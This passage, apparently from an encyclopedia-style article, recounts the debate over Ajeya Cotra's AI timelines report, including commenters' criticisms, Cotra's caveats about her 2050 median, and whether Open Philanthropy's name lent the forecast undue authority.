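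Two commenters thought it was too early to call the forecast wrong. Titotal pointed out that AGI had not arrived. Barnett noted that Cotra's economic definition of TAI was demanding, and put his own median for it at about 2045. Another commenter tried to compare Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter took these half-joking statements to imply a median of 2028–2030, which could prove further from the truth than Cotra's 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he had told Cotra nobody knew the date, and that this was better than a detailed wrong answer.

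Cotra's model gave other forecasters a structure they could correct, and some of them soon used it to reach earlier dates than hers. But its own median was a poor guide to when AI would become powerful, even if transformative AI in her strict economic sense is still decades away.

### Its public authority

Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". Cotra used milder labels, describing the report as an unfinished draft and not the organisation's view. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" in 2020 and that she would have given noticeably different numbers on different days. Many people who repeated the 2050 date left out these caveats.

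The CHAI researcher agreed that some communities had deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money. The researcher saw similar deference to Yudkowsky among his own followers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, had seen the reports as honest attempts to reason in public. He granted that the authors' jobs at a large funder complicated matters, but thought this was much less important than having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep the opinions of funders and friends from influencing a forecast.

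Cotra told 80,000 Hours that most of the demand for such deep research had come from Karnofsky. She thought that under other leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group such as the Future of Humanity Institute to do it. The same forecast would then have appeared without a major funder's name on it, and readers might have found it easier to treat as one opinion among several. If the account of the 2018 talk is accurate, readers were also missing some competing opinions, because people who took earlier dates seriously were keeping quiet about them.

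Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While someone else shouts for the passengers to get into the lifeboats, the man announces that his analysis shows a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. Shlegeris replied that this man was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly. His reply defends Open Philanthropy's grants better than it defends the published forecast, since most people would see only the forecast.

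How much the report misled people depends on what they believed before it. One defender of the report recalled that many effective altruists had expected AI even later, and that Cotra had argued against putting much probability after 2100. The report's 2050 estimate moved them in the right direction. Deferring to Cotra was riskiest for people who already expected AI by the 2030s, and Karnofsky said in 2021 that her work had lengthened his timelines.
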